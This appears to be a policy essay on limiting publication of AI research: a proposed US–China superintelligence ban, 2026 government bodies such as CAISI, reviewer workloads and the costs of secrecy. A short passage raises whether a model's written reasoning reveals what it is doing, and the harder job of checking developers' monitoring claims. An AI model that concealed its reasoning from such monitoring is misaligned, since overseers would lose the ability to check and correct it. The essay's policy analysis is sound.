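Ordinary machine learning could easily fall within the definition. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers, and that the research restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The article covers methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut compute. In their notes, however, they say the ban must cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. A student who made a small model train 5% faster would not be covered by the article's wording, but might be covered by the broader ban described in the notes.

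They reply that researchers could ask the agency for a ruling and that work on specific applications would be exempt. But general methods often begin as work on one application. Even the transformer began mainly as a better way to translate text, and a reviewer applying this exemption might well have let it through. These measures are therefore a more convincing way to limit the burden on people who work far from the frontier than to define which research is banned.

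Secrecy would also make it harder for states to check on each other. Open papers show rivals what a country's scientists can do, and the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Barnett and Scher themselves ask whether tight security at AI companies might be harmful because it limits what other countries can see.

The draft replaces openness with inspection, which puts companies' trade secrets at risk. A developer would have to show the agency all the training code and data for any run above 10²² operations, and the agency would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. Inspectors looking for forbidden methods would therefore see lawful ones too. Inspectors could not take data out of the training facility, and Scher proposes software that reports violations without showing the rest of the code,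 but he has not solved how to prove to a suspicious government that the software checked all the code and gave the right result. Companies in both countries would have good reason to doubt that their methods would stay secret.

Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a ban's monitoring of researchers and central control of chips, and Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. They answer that the alternative is worse, because without a ban perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That reply is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. It also leaves out who would gain from the ban. Two governments would decide which research the world may do. Companies that already have strong models could keep selling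 them, while newcomers could not train rivals. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could negotiate lighter inspection of sensitive sites, which would give them the best opportunity to continue the research in secret.

The agreement is weakest against a single country that refuses to join and lets its researchers publish. Scher and colleagues propose denying non-members AI chips and letting members impose trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence. None of these measures could remove a paper from the internet, and using force over a publication would be disproportionate. A member could also leave on twelve months' notice. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, but its researchers would keep their knowledge.

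Someone who read the paper would still need chips to use its method. Within the coalition, inspectors would reject any run above 10²² operations that used an unapproved method, whoever had published it. The agency could also lower the compute limits in response. The chip controls would therefore contain much of the damage from one publication, though each new method would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway. They regard even one failure with superintelligence as unacceptable, a standard that no arms treaty of this size has met.

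### The American and Chinese governments in late 2026

Neither government has announced support for anything like this. After President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese version calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are otherwise nearly identical. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange no later than November. Neither description mentions limits on research.

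On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

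Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In a speech there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He also said the technology had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". A treaty giving an international agency power over American laboratories would conflict sharply with his opposition to globalist regulation.

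China's position on a research ban is less clear, because its public commitments in these talks go no further than the American ones. Its draft export rules of October 2026 would leave Chinese researchers free to publish.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, is among the American politicians who want stronger measures. In November she called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The incident channel resembles the secure line between officials in the second stage of MIRI's timetable. But countries have set up such lines while continuing to compete, and the American and Chinese governments have both said they want the benefits of AI as well as protection from its risks.

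## What the cases have in common and who could enforce such limits

Any national or international limit on publication needs someone to read the research and decide what to hold back. Past and proposed arrangements give that job to very different people.

| Regime or proposal | Who decides | Private work covered | Trigger | Time limit | Appeal | Compensation | Publication prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
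| Restricted Data (nuclear) | Energy Department, with Defense on weapons | Yes | Subject matter | None | No hearing for authors | For some lost patent rights | Delayed one magazine article by months |
| Patent secrecy orders | Agency heads, through the patent office | Yes, after a patent application | Harm to national security | One year, renewable without limit | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if the inventor proves a loss | Yes, with 6,471 orders in force in September 2024 |
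| NSA review of cryptography papers, 1981 | The author, on NSA advice | Yes, if the author submits | A draft on codes | None | Advisory committee | None | Rarely, if ever |
| Bird flu review, 2011–12 | Journals, on a board's advice | Yes | Officials' referral | None | Second review of revised papers | None | Delayed by months |
| Biology funding policy, 2026 | Funding agencies | Mostly no | A risky experiment | None | Outside review of borderline projects | None | No, it stops experiments |
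| US export controls | Commerce Department | Yes, while unpublished | Sharing listed technology with foreigners | 90 days for most licence decisions | Within Commerce | None | Seldom, because published work is exempt |
| Company secrecy | The company | Its own work only | Commercial value | The company's choice | None | None | Yes, until a leak or rediscovery |
| Codebreaking results, 2026 | Two companies, after consulting agencies | Yes | A dangerous discovery | None announced | None | None | Yes, as of early December 2026 |
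| Proposed US classification law | Agencies that Congress names | Yes | Danger of the research | None | Little, on the nuclear model | Unspecified | Untested |
| Proposed international ban | A new agency under US and Chinese control | Yes | Progress toward superintelligence | Until researchers can show safety | None | Possible pay for other work | Untested |

Secrecy lasted longest where a few people held the information and had their own reasons to keep quiet, as IBM's cipher designers did. It failed fastest where many people could find the same facts and the government could not stop them all, as with the hydrogen bomb article. Formal power mattered less than one might expect. The born-secret rule, the strictest American regime, delayed that article by only about eight months, while two AI companies withheld their codebreaking results without any public order.

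The controls with the firmest legal basis also reach the fewest people. A government can refuse a grant or hold an employee to a secrecy agreement with little legal risk, but neither power affects a company or hobbyist who doesn't seek its money or work for it. Courts seldom issue a final ruling on rules that cover everyone, because officials tend to back down first. As a result, nobody knows whether a broad rule would survive a court challenge. American officials dropped the hydrogen bomb case, loosened the encryption rules during Bernstein's lawsuit, and withdrew their letter to Anthropic a week after a customer sued. The Dutch government granted Fouchier his licence.

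Patent secrecy orders are the only regime with a fixed term, an appeal and a right to claim compensation. The number of orders has risen despite these safeguards.

This record probably misses some secrets that were kept successfully. But some of the secrecy attributed to the rules would have happened anyway, since a company can withhold a profitable method without a law requiring it.

### What the agencies know and what they lack

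No American agency now has both the legal power to restrict private AI research and the staff to judge it.

The Department of Energy's classification office has the most experience in deciding which scientific facts are secret. The department's *Other Defense Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $86.3 million for the security programme that includes this work, up from $78.4 million in 2026. Only part of that would go to classification, because the programme also pays for headquarters guards and background-check systems. The department also attributes the increase to funds it moved from another account, mainly to protect senior officials and run computer systems. The Department of Energy (2025) asked for more support for classification in 2026, but Congress gave the wider security programme slightly less than the year before.

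The office keeps its guidance in an electronic system so that staff at many sites classify the same topic in the same way. An AI office could do the same, but an entry on training methods might need rewriting several times a year, whereas the physics of nuclear weapons changes slowly. The existing classifiers know weapons rather than language models, though they could get help from the department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers.

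The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, has the widest existing power over private technology. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025, and its several hundred staff handle tens of thousands of licence applications a year. A typical application names a product, a buyer and a destination, so officials can check whether the buyer works for a foreign army. A paper has no particular buyer to check. The bureau's engineers know chips and machine tools, and would have to learn to predict what any reader could do with a training method.

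VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to probe top models for dangerous abilities and to handle an encryption crisis, but he names no source for this judgment. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that people widely credit the much smaller CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Both can be right, because the NSA has tens of thousands of people at its Maryland headquarters and expertise in hacking and codes, while CAISI has a few specialists who have worked on training models. The NSA has no authority over what private American scientists publish.

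### CAISI in 2026

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, is part of NIST, the government's standards institute, and was renamed CAISSI in the autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The unit has no power to block a model or a paper, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other agencies have any legal duty to listen to it.

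CAISI lost leaders and influence during 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May CAISI took down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order on frontier models. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the unit. Testing continued inside the government.

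The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The post still had no permanent holder on 8 November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the administration had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute the unit's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

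CAISI has almost stopped publishing its research, though the Associated Press writes that it has stopped. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Because this exception concerns a foreign competitor, Americans have lost more information about the models their own companies make than about foreign ones.

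CAISI's budget is small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly six to eight times the money, depending on the figure used, and more than three times the staff. In the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models, Transformer found several weaknesses credited to the British institute and none to CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some in private.

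A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the unit needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agrees that it needs more. He told Congress that the government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more elsewhere, and he wants them to come for "tours of duty".

Tours of duty would suit model testing better than reviewing secret methods. An engineer who spent a year reading unpublished methods from five companies would return to one of them knowing which ideas had failed at the others. California law would make that hard to prevent, so companies would have good reason to submit as little as possible. A review office would probably need career staff, or long paid breaks before reviewers returned to industry, and either would cost more than CAISI can spend now.

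### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The force advises and reports. It has 120 days to report its findings, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027 if the period began when Trump announced the force on 4 October.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Those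 authorities do not allow the government to classify a company's own training methods, so proposing a research secrecy law would go beyond that request. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the force for lacking congressional backing.

Its leaders know law, finance and security. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* His three deputies run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's human resources agency. Experience in financial regulation is relevant because bank examiners routinely read confidential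 records and judge risks without publishing what they saw. But examiners have accounting rules to apply, and no comparable rules exist for judging how dangerous a training method is.

The Justice Department set up a related task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as aimed at foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. Its prosecutors could bring cases against people who steal AI secrets, but an academic who posts her own discovery does not fit that description.

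Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. They also have a practical drawback for limits on publication, because the White House has given the leading role to people who know how to keep secrets, while the unit best able to judge which training methods are worth keeping secret has no permanent head.

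### How many papers someone would have to read

A small staff could handle the routine part of the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025. If an office received 25,000 papers a year, spent ten minutes on each, and selected 500 for twenty hours of close review each, the first stage would take about 4,200 hours and the second 10,000. The total of roughly 14,200 hours would occupy eight full-time reviewers, each working 1,800 hours a year.

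One conference covers only part of the field. arXiv, the website where scientists post papers without peer review, received more than 24,000 new papers in October 2024, across physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects. At that rate, an office that glanced at every paper would see about 288,000 a year.

| Assumption | First look, hours | Close review, hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
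| 25,000 papers, 500 reviewed closely | 4,200 | 10,000 | 8 |
| 25,000 papers, 2,500 reviewed closely | 4,200 | 50,000 | 30 |
| 288,000 papers, 1,000 reviewed closely | 48,000 | 20,000 | 38 |

Even 38 reviewers would be a small office by federal standards. The estimate depends mostly on how many papers the office reads closely, and a cautious office would read more.

Deadlines would increase the staff needed far more than the number of papers does. Conference papers arrive together, and a licensing office bound by the safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censors would have to decide quickly. If the office had 14 days to release each of the 25,000 papers or go to court, it would have to do 14,200 hours of work in ten working days. That would take about 177 people, most of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year.

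Mistakes are a bigger problem than the time review takes. If five of the 25,000 papers were dangerous, and a ten-minute look caught four of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the office would read about 504 papers closely to find four, and would miss the fifth. If the close readers also misjudged one harmless paper in twenty, they would hold back 25 harmless papers along with the four dangerous ones. These error rates are invented, but better ones would be hard to achieve when so few papers are dangerous.

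#### What the count leaves out

Methods also spread outside papers. In December 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, in a blog post with code. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half the compute of the usual method. An office that reviewed only conference submissions would have missed it. Jordan then joined OpenAI and took what he knew with him, which reviewing documents could not have prevented.

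Programmers also publish code in small changes, which are hard to police. Someone might add a few lines to a public training program and note only that it now runs faster. A speaker might reveal a detail left out of a paper while answering a question at a talk. Covering all this would require monitoring websites, meetings and private messages, which reviewers of submitted papers are not equipped to do.

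The scarcest resource would be people who can recognise a large compute multiplier before anyone has used it at scale. DeepSeek's scoring method looked like a modest efficiency gain when it appeared in early 2024. A reviewer could test a claim by repeating the experiment, but some methods show their full value only in large runs. One test at 10²³ operations would take 16 H100 chips about ten weeks, and the reviewer would also have to run the old method for comparison. Checking even 20 suspicious papers a year this way would require a sizeable cluster and much of CAISI's current budget.

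The researchers who built the leading models would not need most of these tests, but each of their employers has a reason to call a rival's open method dangerous and its own harmless.

### What secrecy would cost

#### Outside scrutiny

Officials can use the power to withhold dangerous research to hide embarrassing research as well. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed staff not to release documents about experiments on humans if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Government-funded doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how it moved through the body. The secrecy protected the officials and had little to do with bomb design. The public learned who most of the patients were only in the 1990s, after the journalist Eileen Welsome traced them and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opened many of the files.

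An AI office would have similar temptations, because test results can embarrass companies the government favours. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only an AI agent's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers need a record of every step. Those records may also show a competitor how the agent works, and a company or censor could cite that as a reason to withhold them.

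Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to trust one another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". To help create a common measure, it published a commercially sensitive record of its own progress in perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits partly in terms of perplexity. A law that covered all data on how fast AI methods improve could make such a disclosure a crime.

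#### Safety research

Fusion research is mixed evidence on whether secrecy slows useful science. In the 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each kept secret their research on generating electricity from nuclear fusion. When they disclosed much of it at a conference in Geneva in 1958, their scientists found that they had separately worked on many of the same ideas. Openness ended some of this duplication, but fusion power remained extremely difficult, so secrecy was not the main obstacle.

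AI safety researchers would probably lose more, because their work is closely tied to general training methods. Paul Christiano, who leads CAISI's work on AI safety, co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from people's judgments of their behaviour. The paper was motivated by concern that AI would pursue the wrong goals. Companies later used the method to turn raw language models into helpful assistants, which made the models far more valuable. A reviewer who foresaw this would have had to choose between stopping the paper, which would have denied safety researchers elsewhere one of their main tools, and allowing a method that sped up the whole industry.

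Limits on publication can also hinder safety checks. OpenAI now argues that developers should show they can monitor a model before going past an agreed level of capability. Whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing depends partly on how its developer trained it, so outside researchers who cannot learn the training method will find it harder to check a developer's claim that it can monitor the model.

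#### Too many secrets

Officials tend to classify too much, as some who defended secrecy have admitted. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought officials classified documents mainly to avoid embarrassment.

A better measure comes from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies that reviews refusals to declassify documents. It has released at least part of the disputed material in most cases it has decided. This shows that officials from other agencies often disagree with the agency that refused, but not that most secrets are unnecessary, since people presumably appeal the weakest refusals. The panel has no power over Restricted Data, so researchers under a born-secret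 AI law would not have this protection unless Congress added it.

### Ways to reduce the costs

Supporters of secrecy can answer many of these objections with better rules. For example, the rules could exempt warnings of dangerous behaviour, incident reports and test results. The Wassenaar countries similarly exempted the exchange of information about software flaws in 2017. An exemption for test results would be fairly easy to apply and would address Kapoor's concern. Training methods invented for safety are harder to exempt, because an author could describe almost any improvement in reliability as safety work. Christiano's 2017 paper would have qualified for an exemption for safety methods and still spread a valuable method.

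Expiry dates suit AI methods better than weapons. Ordinary American classification usually lasts up to ten years unless officials set another date. If AI methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and a 3x method from the start of that period would no longer matter. Rivals would make up for not having the method within about a year anyway, so withholding it for one year would capture most of the benefit. Congress could require the agency to persuade a judge before each extension, to prevent the automatic renewals that have let patent secrecy orders accumulate.

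A publication limit with an expiry date would not satisfy people who fear superintelligence. They worry less about one firm's lead than about the total stock of public methods, which grows with every release, however late. By their argument, such a limit would only postpone the danger, though a year's delay might still give governments time to improve controls on chips.

An independent appeal would also help, especially if the body hearing it had its own technical staff. Retired industry researchers and academics could serve if the government paid them well, gave them clearances and barred them from using what they read. A judge could hold closed hearings, as courts already do in cases involving classified evidence. Small university groups would need legal help, because otherwise mainly companies with large legal departments would be able to appeal against the NSA or the Energy Department.

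Appeals protect authors, but readers do not know that a withheld paper exists. The patent office partly solves this by publishing yearly totals of its secrecy orders, including how many it lifted and which agencies requested them. An AI review office could publish the same figures, along with the number of papers it received and its average decision time. Outsiders could then at least see how many papers it withheld each year.
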